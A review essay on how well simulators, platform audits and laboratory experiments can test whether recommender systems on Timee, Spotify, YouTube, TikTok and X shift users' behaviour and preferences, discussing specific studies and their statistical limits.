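Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts, provides a more direct test. Workers save job templates, such as "kitchen staff" at a certain restaurant, and get notified when the firm posts a shift. The existing recommender shows each worker the 16 templates they are most likely to save. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) argue that this wastes attention on popular templates that rarely lead to shifts. They designed a recommender that gives more exposure to templates with many shifts, especially unfilled shifts.

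The simulation covered 1,000 workers and 838 templates from Hokkaido and used Timee's predictions of which workers would save which templates. Then, from 12 January to 11 February 2026, Timee used the new recommender throughout Aomori prefecture and kept the old one in neighbouring Iwate.

| Outcome | Simulation | Live trial |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of active templates | Rises quickly | Up by 0.57 workers per template per day |
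| Templates newly saved | Falls | No clear change |
| Matches between workers and shifts | Rise gradually | Up by 9.0 per day |
| Share of places filled | Rises from 67.4% to 82.2% | Down by 0.2 percentage points |

The simulation correctly predicted that exposure and matches would rise. But the share of places filled hardly changed in the live results, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.6 to +1.2 percentage points. Matches can rise without an increase in that share if firms also post more places.

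Sekiya and colleagues reasonably point out that workers' saved lists change slowly, so a month may be too short to see the full benefit. But in their simulation, about 60% of the eventual gain in workers' chances of finding a shift appears within 25 rounds. They based the activity in a round on daily figures, though they warn that rounds don't correspond exactly to days. If a round is even roughly a day, a good part of the gain should have appeared within a month.

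Their other explanation is more convincing. Firms in Aomori and Iwate were already filling 84–85% of places before the trial, more than the new recommender achieved in the simulation. The simulated market had a third of its places empty, compared with about 15% in the real one, so it was a poor guide to what would happen there.

Although it was based on detailed real data, the simulation also left out boredom of the kind in Knight's model. It used a fixed chance that a worker would save a given template when they saw it. In the live data, that chance fell by about 1.1 percentage points for every previous day on which the worker had seen the template. The new recommender repeated templates less, and the chance that any one showing led to a save rose by half a percentage point. This may be why the predicted fall in newly saved templates didn't appear.

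We should be cautious about all the live estimates because there was only one prefecture on each side of the comparison. If something else changed in Aomori that month, the estimates would include its effect along with the recommender's.

### Choosing a winner in advance

Few researchers outside companies can run a test like Timee's, because live tests need a large user base and the stakes are high (*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, 2026). So most evidence on whether simulators can predict the result of an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives each user one of two versions, comes from companies that want to use the simulators.

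*Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an early example from Spotify, reports that the simulator's assessments correlated strongly with live results. To build the simulator, researchers shuffled the songs in real listening sessions and trained a model to predict whether each user would finish or skip a song. Shuffling stopped the old recommender from determining which songs came first.

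The simulator is also relevant to Russell's worry about long-horizon recommenders. Spotify used it to train a recommender by reinforcement learning to maximise the number of songs that people finish over a whole session. But in the version used for training, a user's response to a song doesn't depend on what they have just heard, so the best policy is to play the songs they are most likely to finish. However far ahead the recommender plans, it can't increase its reward by changing the simulated user, so it could not discover the detour in Kasirzadeh and Evans's model.

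A strong correlation can help a company choose between recommenders, but it doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size. If a simulator predicts gains of 1%, 2% and 3% when the real gains are 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is perfect.

### Users built on language models

Many recent simulators replace the statistical model of a user with a language model that plays a person. The language model receives a description of the person, often with a record of their actions so far, and then a page of recommendations. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), for example, the page is a text list of films, games or books with short descriptions, and clicking an item shows more detail.

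One way to check these simulated users is to see whether they prefer better recommenders. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026), they ranked recommendations from more sophisticated algorithms highest, then popular items, then random ones. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass, since almost any sensible user would prefer popular films to random ones.

Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *SimUSER*, had access to 55 live A/B tests of recommendation strategies, which measured how many pages people visited. Results from their simulated users correlated better with the live results than did results from two earlier simulators. They also asked another language model, GPT-4o, to rate how human the behaviour seemed. These ratings are much weaker evidence, because a simulated user can seem human and still behave differently from typical shoppers or viewers.

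Shopify ran a larger check of this kind, but on shop designs instead of recommenders. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) sent 600 simulated shoppers to each of 50 online shops that had tried a new visual design on real customers. In 77% of shops, the new design changed the rate at which people added products to their baskets in the same direction in the simulation as it had with real customers. The correlation between the simulated and real changes was 0.55, so the simulation accounted for about 30% of the variation between shops.

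Li and colleagues based the simulated shoppers on each shop's own traffic. Each shopper has something to shop for and a profile with five dimensions: sensitivity to price, willingness to explore, and interest in luxury, performance and ethics. Without these profiles, agreement on direction fell to 44% and the correlation to 0.02. The simulation therefore needed differences between users, and five dimensions captured enough of them to be useful. But Li and colleagues removed the whole profile at once, so we can't tell whether one dimension would have been enough or 20 would have been better.

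*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the size of a simulated effect with the real one. It used 10,000 simulated users to repeat a large Asian shopping platform's live A/B test of two ranking policies. The table shows five of the simulators, all built on the same small language model. The middle column shows how often each one predicted a real shopper's next action exactly, and the last shows the simulated effect on click-through as a percentage of the real effect.

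| Simulator | Next actions predicted | Share of real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shop-R1 | 19% | 16% |
| AlignUSER | 25% | 2% |
| STA | 29% | 30% |
| Customer-R1 | 31% | 19% |
| OPTD | 32% | 71% |

Customer-R1 and OPTD predict the next action almost equally well, but OPTD's estimate of the effect is nearly four times as large as Customer-R1's and much closer to the true value. Evidently, accuracy in predicting what people do under the current recommender doesn't guarantee accuracy in predicting how they would respond to another one.

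Zhao and colleagues developed OPTD and trained it on records from this platform. Much more capable general-purpose models were no more accurate. GPT-6 Sol estimated the effect at 158% of its real size and GPT-6 Luna at 215%. Every simulator got the direction right, but the test included only one pair of policies, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

### A crowd of average people

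A simulated audience could match a real one on average and still be much less varied. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, using three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with live streams and shopping. They gave language models a user's profile, history and current situation, and asked them to predict what the user did.

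The best model Chen and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall. Most models did poorly at predicting whether someone would like or share an item, and giving them longer histories did not reliably help. More importantly, the models systematically overestimated how often people act and were too polite and positive to imitate dissatisfied users. Simulated users' behaviour also overlapped heavily, while real users were clearly distinct from one another. Chen and colleagues describe this as a drift towards a "positive average person".

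They tested models from about a year ago, and newer ones may be better. *OmniSimulator* (2026) tries to narrow the gap on the same benchmark by training small models on reasoning that led a larger model to correct predictions. The GPT-6 models responded too strongly in Zhao and colleagues' test, which suggests that greater general ability alone won't fix the problem.

This flattening could seriously distort a study of manipulation. In the detour example, whether manipulation was worthwhile could depend on the share of users who responded to it. If simulated users are nearly identical, almost all or almost none of them will respond, and the simulation may be wrong about everyone. Simulated users who are too agreeable are also less likely to get annoyed and leave, which is what protects real people from a bad recommender.

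### Changed clicks and changed preferences

All these live comparisons measure behaviour (clicks, pages visited, products added to baskets, or shifts filled). A simulator whose users have fixed tastes could predict all of these perfectly. As with the second campaign speech, a new slate can change what people choose without changing their preferences, so passing an A/B test doesn't show whether a simulator could predict a preference shift.

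Chen and colleagues measured how people's interests change over time. For each user, they calculated the proportion of interest categories that two consecutive days did not share. This averaged 0.63 for real users but only 0.17 in LoCoMo, a synthetic dataset of people's lives over long periods. They conclude that synthetic users fail to reproduce how real interests evolve.

But a high figure doesn't require any change in preferences. If someone has ten permanent interests and looks at a random five each day, then on average 65% of the categories they view over two consecutive days will appear on only one of those days, which is close to the 0.63 for Kuaishou's users. The gap between 0.63 and 0.17 could mean that real people's preferences change more than those of simulated users, or just that real people have more interests.

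To test a simulator's predictions about preferences, a platform would need to randomly assign people to two recommenders for several months and then show both groups the same items. Spotify's shuffled sessions would suit this last stage, because the order of the songs doesn't depend on either recommender. Any remaining difference in what the groups chose would be evidence that the recommenders had shifted their preferences, in the loose sense that doesn't separate changed tastes from what people had learned along the way. Researchers could then compare that difference with the simulator's forecast. The forecast could come from a model that learns from users' histories how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues proposed such a model but tested it only on simulated people.

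## Audits of deployed recommenders

Few platforms let outside researchers assign users to different recommenders for months, so researchers who want evidence about a live service usually have to audit it. They check what the service shows to accounts they control or to people who share their records. An audit uses the platform's real recommender, so researchers don't have to guess how it works, but the users in an audit are often accounts that behave in very simple ways.

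### Bots, browsing records and donated data

Automated accounts, also called sock puppets, give researchers the most control. Researchers can create two accounts that differ in one respect, compare the feeds, and see everything the platform recommends. But they also have to choose each account's interests. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) gave each account a topic, such as vaccination or US politics, and a stance on it. They also gave most accounts an interest in cooking. When a language model classified a video as matching these interests, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. It skipped all other videos after a second or two.

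A scripted account acts as a simplified user on a real platform. It has two or three preference dimensions, responds according to a rule that researchers wrote, and never changes its tastes. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) call such accounts "flat" in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*.

Browsing records come from people with real tastes, often cover many months, and show which site someone visited just before a video. However, a list of web addresses doesn't include the recommendations the person saw and ignored. A browser extension can capture these by saving a copy of each page, if volunteers agree to install it.

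People can also donate data to researchers, since European privacy law lets them request a platform's record of their activity. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, consider this the most natural evidence of how people behave, but it doesn't allow controlled comparisons. They cite an analysis of donated TikTok histories by Zannettou and colleagues, in which people left most videos unfinished. Many automated accounts watch far more of each video.

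### Bots that copy a real viewer

Giving an automated account a real person's viewing history makes it less artificial. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, chose 125 histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 93 came from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who accounted for only about 1% of the available histories, and 32 from viewers of mostly centrist news.

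For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos. At that point YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the others each followed a rule:

- watch the top recommendation in the sidebar;
- watch a random one of the top 30 in the sidebar;
- watch a random one of the top 15 on the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated

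gap = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos.

The gap was positive for all three rules, so the bots that relied on recommendations saw less partisan content than the people they had copied. A negative gap would have meant that the recommender pushed people further than they would go by themselves. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. Thirty more far-right videos widened it by roughly one standard deviation of the partisanship score. Another experiment, with viewers of far-left channels, had similar results.

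The design also helps explain why, in earlier browsing records, people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more. After such a burst, the bots that followed recommendations saw less partisan content than the real viewers chose, which suggests that the viewers' own interests had changed rather than that the recommender had overreacted.

In another experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage also became neutral on average in about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When the bots first watched 120 videos from the far-right history instead of 30, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage adjusted more slowly.

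Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences. I would be more cautious, because the gap separates the recommender's current suggestions from the person's current choices but doesn't show where those choices came from.

The real viewers picked their videos from pages that YouTube's recommender had arranged, and years of earlier recommendations may have helped form their tastes. YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce what it calls borderline content, so the results don't apply to earlier versions. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, which might have affected how the recommender responded.

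### A very small audience

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) recorded both what real people watched and what YouTube recommended to them. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that logged their visits and saved copies of YouTube pages, for a median of 133 days. Experts had classified some channels as extremist and others as "alternative", a milder category that overlaps with what other researchers call anti-woke.

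About 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6% watched anything from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people in this sample, so the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0 to 4.6%). Even among people who watched an extremist channel at least once, mean viewing time on these channels was 8.1 minutes a week and the median was 0.6, so a simulation that gave every user the average amount would misrepresent almost all of them.

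To find out how often recommendations led people down a "rabbit hole", Chen, Nyhan and colleagues applied four conditions, one after another.

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
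| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most of the audience had other ways to reach these channels. For extremist channels, 55% of views came from the channel's own subscribers, and about half of views of alternative and extremist videos came directly from outside YouTube. Viewers also tended to have scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier.

These findings make it unlikely that the recommender was leading large numbers of ordinary viewers to extremist channels in 2020. They are less informative about earlier years. Someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2018 and subscribed would count in 2020 as a person who already wanted that content. The survey of attitudes also took place before YouTube's 2019 changes, so earlier recommendations could have influenced the answers. If the figure of 3% of participants held across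 YouTube's American audience, it would represent several million people. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

### Why blind followers drift

Other audits of YouTube seemed to show the opposite. Haroon and colleagues, for example, found that recommendations became more extreme for accounts that followed them automatically. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) ask how a recommender can favour extreme content without causing people to consume much of it.

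The simulation has 600 users, 600 items and five topics from far left to far right. Each user has a position on a line from left to right, and an item's value to a user depends on the item's topic and the user's position. The far-left and far-right topics have 75 items each and appeal strongly to only a few users. The recommender, which has no information about politics, finds the ten users whose histories most resemble the current user's and suggests 20 items that they consumed.

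In one version, a new user starts with a single item and then picks recommendations at random, as many audit accounts do. The share of far-left and far-right items rises whichever item the user starts with. For a user who starts with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations grows from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so the share starts near chance and then exceeds it.

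The drift probably happens because fans of a small topic tend to have watched many of the same items. Suppose a far-right enthusiast has watched 40 of the 75 far-right items and a centrist has watched 40 of the 200 centrist ones. If a new user watches a random far-right item, there is a 53% chance that the enthusiast has watched it too. For a random centrist item, the chance that the centrist has watched it is 20%. A few random far-right picks can therefore make a new user look very similar to the enthusiasts, so the recommender suggests more of what the enthusiasts watched.

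In the other version, users choose each recommended item with a probability proportional to how much they value it. Centrists then rarely pick far-right items, and the recommender rarely suggests them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare each topic's share of consumption with the share it would have if users chose from the whole catalogue according to their tastes. By that standard, the recommender reduces consumption of the extreme topics on average. The same reasoning applies to any niche subject, and they give the example of Japanese carpentry.

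The model is a good argument against treating an account that clicks on anything as a typical person. But it is a toy model with one preference dimension and fixed tastes, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested only one set of parameters. They compare it to an existence proof. It shows that the two kinds of evidence can both be right, but not that this is why they differ on YouTube. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots also followed recommendations blindly, yet their viewing did not tend to become more extreme over time. The bots had started with 60 videos chosen by a real person, which gave the recommender much more information than a single video would.

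### One more interest

The results of recent TikTok audits depend heavily on the tastes that researchers give an account. Pecher and colleagues ran 64 accounts in September 2025, each with a polarising topic. Half of them first watched 25 cooking videos and then 25 on their topic. Cooking videos soon filled their feeds, with almost nothing on the polarising topics and only a little on US politics. Watching another 25 videos on their topic three days later made hardly any difference.

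The other accounts began with only the polarising topic, but they still watched any cooking videos that TikTok recommended. The table shows how many videos on each topic TikTok recommended over 15 days to the eight accounts interested in that topic.

| Topic | Videos recommended |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

For the political accounts, politics now made up most of the feed and cooking about a quarter. Depending on which group they tested, an auditor who tested only one could have concluded that TikTok suppresses politics or that it shows little else. The difference came from one additional interest at the start. Real people have many more than two interests, and it is not obvious which group they would resemble.

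The accounts interested in one side of US politics mostly saw videos from that side, with no drift over time. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four more accounts that watched both sides equally. At first, about 85% of the political videos these accounts saw were left-leaning, and the share later rose to about 90%.

This differs from the best-known audit of TikTok, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 323 runs from the 27 weeks around the 2024 campaign. Each account watched up to 400 videos from one party's side and then, for six days, whatever TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more from the other side, and most of it attacked Democrats. Differences in likes, views and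 similar measures didn't explain the skew.

*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), a preprint, reports that only 23% of the recommended videos had the transcripts needed to classify them, though a check suggested that these were representative. A survey of 1,008 American users gives the result some support, because Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing positive content about their own side. The researchers' own account of the project, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, says that they can't tell whether the skew was deliberate or arose from the mix of content available, and that their bots represent only the start of someone's time on TikTok.

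TikTok or the supply of political videos may have changed between the two audits. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States could account for the left-leaning videos in their sample. The audits also used different kinds of accounts, so we can't attribute the reversal to the recommender.

### Trying to repeat an audit

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat two earlier audits of TikTok. The published code for one audit was incomplete, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. TikTok had changed the structure of its pages and added many more advertisements and livestreams. It also banned 20 of their accounts, 15 of them after the study had ended.

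Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok in early 2025, about three and a half years after one of the originals. The earlier audits had found that following a creator affected recommendations most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. They then requested the accounts' data from TikTok and found that most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website, so the recommender may never have received those signals.

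Watching videos may not always be enough to change an account's recommendations. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not receive meaningfully political recommendations.

The choice of measure also affected the results, as it did in Winecoff and colleagues' replication of a simulation. When Mosnar and colleagues compared feeds in different countries by the proportion of hashtags that videos shared, location seemed to have a very large effect. The effect was much smaller when they counted two videos as similar if they had any hashtag in common. Repeating some tests straight away produced the same conclusions, so chance was not the main reason the findings later stopped holding.

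Audits of other platforms face similar difficulties. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that YouTube has withdrawn the data access that made many audits of the platform possible. Bekavac and Mayer list Elon Musk's promises to update X's recommender every 24 to 48 hours and to replace it with a version of the language model Grok.

### Richer accounts on X

Morosini and colleagues tried to make automated accounts less simplistic by using a language model to simulate each user. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types, and created 80 accounts for each. For 24 days starting on US election day in November 2024, the model processed the posts each account was shown on X and chose whether to like them, follow the author, read the replies or move on.

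Morosini and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed showed users more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed of accounts they followed. Left-leaning posts were no more common overall, and right-leaning users saw fewer of them. They also changed the age, gender or location on some accounts while keeping the persona the same. On average this had almost no effect, but for particular personas it increased or reduced some kinds of content, so an audit with only one type of user could have found an effect in either direction.

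They argue that any bias in how the language model behaves cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona. This is reasonable for changes of age, gender and location, but less so for comparisons between left-wing and right-wing users, because the model may imitate one group better than the other.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, compared volunteers' values with their feeds. The A.V. Club's *X's algorithm effectively ragebaits Democrats* reports that the likelihood of a reply was the best predictor of whether a post would appear, and that Democrats saw more posts likely to anger them, perhaps partly because of how they behave on X. People often reply to posts they dislike. A recommender that treats those replies as interest will show them more such posts, even if their preferences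 don't change.

### Adding a language model to YouTube

In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested a hypothetical recommender. They used histories from the same browsing panel as the counterfactual bots, and the 30 sidebar recommendations that YouTube gave to bots that replayed those histories. Three language models then reordered those recommendations based on summaries of the last ten videos watched. The test covered 9,848 short viewing sessions from 97 people.

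When the models were told only to personalise, their ordering matched people's interests better than YouTube's did, but it also favoured videos from each person's own political side. For people who had already watched conspiratorial or extremist videos, two of the three models moved more such videos towards the top. The third did not, apparently because it tends to refuse openly partisan requests. Asking the models to broaden the range of views and demote conspiratorial or extremist videos greatly reduced the problem. This made the ordering less relevant than personalisation alone did, but it was still more relevant than YouTube's.

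In tests with artificial histories, the models personalised more by topic than by political side on abortion and immigration, but more by political side on elections. A simulation with a single left-right axis could not represent this difference.

These results are about the order of a list that nobody saw. The labels are also imperfect. When Ghasemian and colleagues checked their method for identifying conspiratorial and extremist videos against human judgements, 38% of the videos it flagged were false positives.

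### From exposure to preference

Audits are more useful for ruling out some effects than for proving them. A recommendation can't change the preferences of someone who never sees it. If only 3% of Chen, Nyhan and colleagues' participants followed a recommendation to unfamiliar alternative or extremist content, then following such recommendations can't have radicalised most of the others during the study. But a skewed feed shows only that a recommender could have changed people.

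An automated account can't show whether a recommender changed users' preferences. Researchers specify the account's preferences, so its preferences under the recommender, u(R), are always the same as its preferences under the alternative, u(B), and the induced preference shift is zero however extreme the feed becomes. Browsing records and donated data come from people whose preferences can change, but they show each person under only one recommender.

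In the TikTok audit by Ibrahim and colleagues, 14.2% of the videos shown to Democratic accounts were anti-Democratic, while 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts were anti-Republican. The rules in the toy models of Krueger and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh and Evans predict opposite effects of this extra exposure on a Democrat. The audit did not measure how users respond, so its results are equally compatible with either prediction and with no change.

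A myopic system would produce the Democratic accounts' feed if people reliably watched or argued with videos that attacked their side, but the feed might also look like the start of the detour in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to vary what real people see and then measure what those people want, as they have done with imitation versions of YouTube and with the feed on X.

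## Laboratory experiments with real people

In a laboratory experiment, researchers control what a recommender shows people and then measure how they respond. The recommender is usually an imitation, and participants often join online from home. But unlike automated accounts, they have tastes and opinions that can change.

### A number that pulls ratings towards it

Many services display a predicted rating beside an item, such as 4.5 stars out of 5. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether this number affects the rating people give after seeing the item themselves. Psychologists call this effect anchoring: people start from a number they are shown and adjust too little from it. The figures below come from a 2011 workshop paper on the experiments, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*.

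In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most also saw a message saying that a recommender predicted they would rate it 1.5 or 4.5. There was no recommender, and the experimenters randomly assigned the number each person saw. Some people saw the message before the episode and others afterwards. One group's message also said that the system was at an early stage and that its prediction was tentative.

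| Message | When people saw it | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| Confident | After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Tentative | Before the episode | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The gap of 0.70 is about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect for a single sentence on a screen.

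The title of the 2013 article refers to preferences, but the experiment measured ratings. A prediction might make people enjoy an episode more, or it might only change the rating they report. The best evidence on this is the second row of the table, where people saw the prediction after watching the episode. It couldn't change how much they had enjoyed watching, but it still produced a gap of 0.55. Adomavicius and colleagues therefore conclude that anchoring probably operates when people are deciding on their rating.

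That explains most of the effect, but perhaps not all of it. The gap was 0.15 larger when people saw the prediction first. With about 30 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so some change in enjoyment is still possible. The finding that people discount a tentative system is also less certain than it looks, because the gap of 0.25 is not significantly different from either zero or 0.70.

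In the second experiment, a real recommender predicted how much each of 197 people would like a programme they hadn't seen. Adomavicius and colleagues then raised some of the displayed predictions by 1.5 points, lowered others by 1.5, and left the rest unchanged or hid them. People who saw a raised prediction rated their programme 0.52 points higher, relative to the true prediction, than people who saw a lowered one. Showing the unaltered prediction made no difference compared with showing none.

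The third experiment used jokes, and each of its 61 participants saw predictions altered by various amounts. On average, each point added to the prediction raised the person's rating by 0.35 points. The correlation between the alteration and the person's response averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across participants. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) also reports that anchoring can differ greatly between users and between items, which makes it hard to correct the ratings afterwards.

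Anchoring can distort a feedback loop even if it changes only what people report. Suppose a system predicts 4 stars for a film that someone would otherwise rate 3. If anchoring pulls ratings toward the prediction by 0.35 stars per star of difference, they report 3.35. The system's measured error falls from 1 to 0.65, so it appears more accurate than it is, and when it retrains on that rating, it overestimates how much this person likes such films. An analyst might see the person's ratings rise over time and infer a preference shift that never happened.

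Later work by the same group found that displayed recommendations also affect how much people are willing to pay, according to ERIM's talk summary, *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*. This makes it harder to dismiss anchoring as a quirk of rating scales. But a prediction may simply be useful information about an item's quality, and people can reasonably pay more for something they expect to like. A better test of whether liking changed would be to let people choose between the sitcom and another programme a week later, without showing them predictions.

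### An imitation YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest laboratory test of whether recommendations change political opinions. Allison Chaney and Brandon Stewart worked on both this study and the well-known simulation in which retrained recommenders made users' consumption more alike.

Liu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. In three of their four experiments, participants first answered questions about a policy issue. About a week later they watched an opening video on that issue and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. They had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video before skipping ahead, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. They then answered questions about the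 issue again.

Each participant used one of two recommenders, assigned at random. The slanted one offered three videos from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other side, while the balanced one offered two from each. Both drew on YouTube's actual recommendations for each video, but not on participants' viewing histories.

The researchers divided participants into liberals, moderates and conservatives according to their earlier answers on the issue. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, while moderates began with one from a randomly chosen side. For the outcome, the researchers combined several survey answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

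| Experiment | Issue | People recruited | Effect of the recommender on policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2021) | Gun control | 2,583 | None detected |
| 2 (April 2022) | Minimum wage | 2,442 | None detected |
| 3 (April 2022) | Minimum wage | 2,826 | Slanted feed moved two groups right, by 0.03 and 0.05 |
| 4 (May 2024) | Minimum wage | 1,032 | None detected |

The total is 8,883 people, although the analysis of the first three experiments covers 6,044 after exclusions for repeat participation or lack of engagement.

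Only two groups moved, conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who began with a conservative video by 0.05. Both effects remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. They might be specific to the minimum wage, since participants in a separate test found conservative videos on that issue particularly easy to recognise from the thumbnail. But the second experiment used the same issue and didn't detect either effect. For moderates, nearly all the effects on trust in the media and on feelings about the other party were also indistinguishable from zero.

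The null results are fairly precise. The first three experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment, which implies 95% confidence intervals of very roughly 0.01 to 0.03 either side of each estimate. For conservatives in the gun control experiment, the interval's upper limit was 0.04. Liu and colleagues equate this with 16% of people moving one step on each of the index's five-point questions.

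### How much the slant changed

The recommender had a clearer effect on what people watched. The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Slanted recommendations also changed how long some moderates watched. In the third experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer, while in the first, those who began with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less.

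A gain of 12 points is about what random clicking would produce, because the slant was mild. A random clicker has a 75% chance of staying on the opening video's side at the first choice. But the recommender bases its slant on the latest video, so one click on the other side reverses it. The chance of choosing a video from the opening side falls to 62.5% at the second choice, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. The average over the four choices is 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced recommender.

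Liu and colleagues describe their intervention as heavy-handed. That is true of the videos people were offered, but the effect on what they watched was small. Over four choices, the slanted recommender replaced an average of about half a video per conservative and a quarter of a video per liberal. It would be surprising if that changed many minds.

Liu and colleagues report that the choice of opening video shifted moderates' attitudes by two or three times the smallest recommender effect they could reliably detect, or somewhere between 0.04 and 0.12. If swapping one video does that, swapping half a video should shift attitudes by roughly 0.02 to 0.06. This estimate is probably too high, because with slanted recommendations the opening video also affected which videos moderates chose next. Any effects in the first three experiments may therefore have been at or below the limit of what those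 experiments could detect.

The fourth experiment is more convincing because participants could not choose their videos. They watched a fixed sequence about the minimum wage, all from one side, that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on anyone. Moderates shown liberal videos differed only modestly in their opinions from moderates shown conservative ones. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something, but the results suggest that even a recommender with complete control over one short session would have little influence on opinions about the minimum wage.

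### Whether a short session can test a slow process

One objection is that 23 minutes is too short to turn a person into an extremist, whereas the worry about feedback loops is that small changes build up over months. A 2023 draft of the study had the bolder title *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, and the published version added "short-term exposure" to the title.

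Liu and colleagues reply that short experiments often change opinions. They reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in *PNAS*, where their study appeared, and found that the median exposure was 101 seconds. In one of these experiments, political videos averaging 52 seconds shifted views on immigration and welfare. The effect of the opening video also shows that their survey could detect persuasion. They argue in the abstract that the burden of proof has shifted to those who claim that algorithms polarise people.

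This is a good reply to the objection that 23 minutes is too short for persuasion, but it doesn't address whether small effects add up over many sessions. Suppose each session with a slanted recommender moves someone by 0.005, far too little for these experiments to detect. If none of the change fades, 100 sessions will move the person by 0.5, or half the length of the scale. If half of the accumulated change fades before the next session, the total will never exceed 0.01. If a tenth fades, it will level off at 0.05. The long-term effect therefore depends on how quickly the changes fade, which Liu and colleagues couldn't determine because they measured attitudes only straight after the session.

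The objection also doesn't apply to models in which each item has a large effect. In Davidson and Ye's simulation, a user with a neutral opinion who sees one item from an extreme moves 45% of the way to that extreme. Two such users who see items from opposite extremes end up 45% of the scale apart. In the laboratory, moderates whose first videos took opposite sides ended up about 4% to 12% of the scale apart, and most had watched several more videos by then. Davidson and Ye's alternative setting, with much weaker influence, gives a gap of 10%, which is far more plausible. The comparison is loose because real videos are less extreme than the items in the model, but a short experiment can still help researchers choose a realistic effect for each item.

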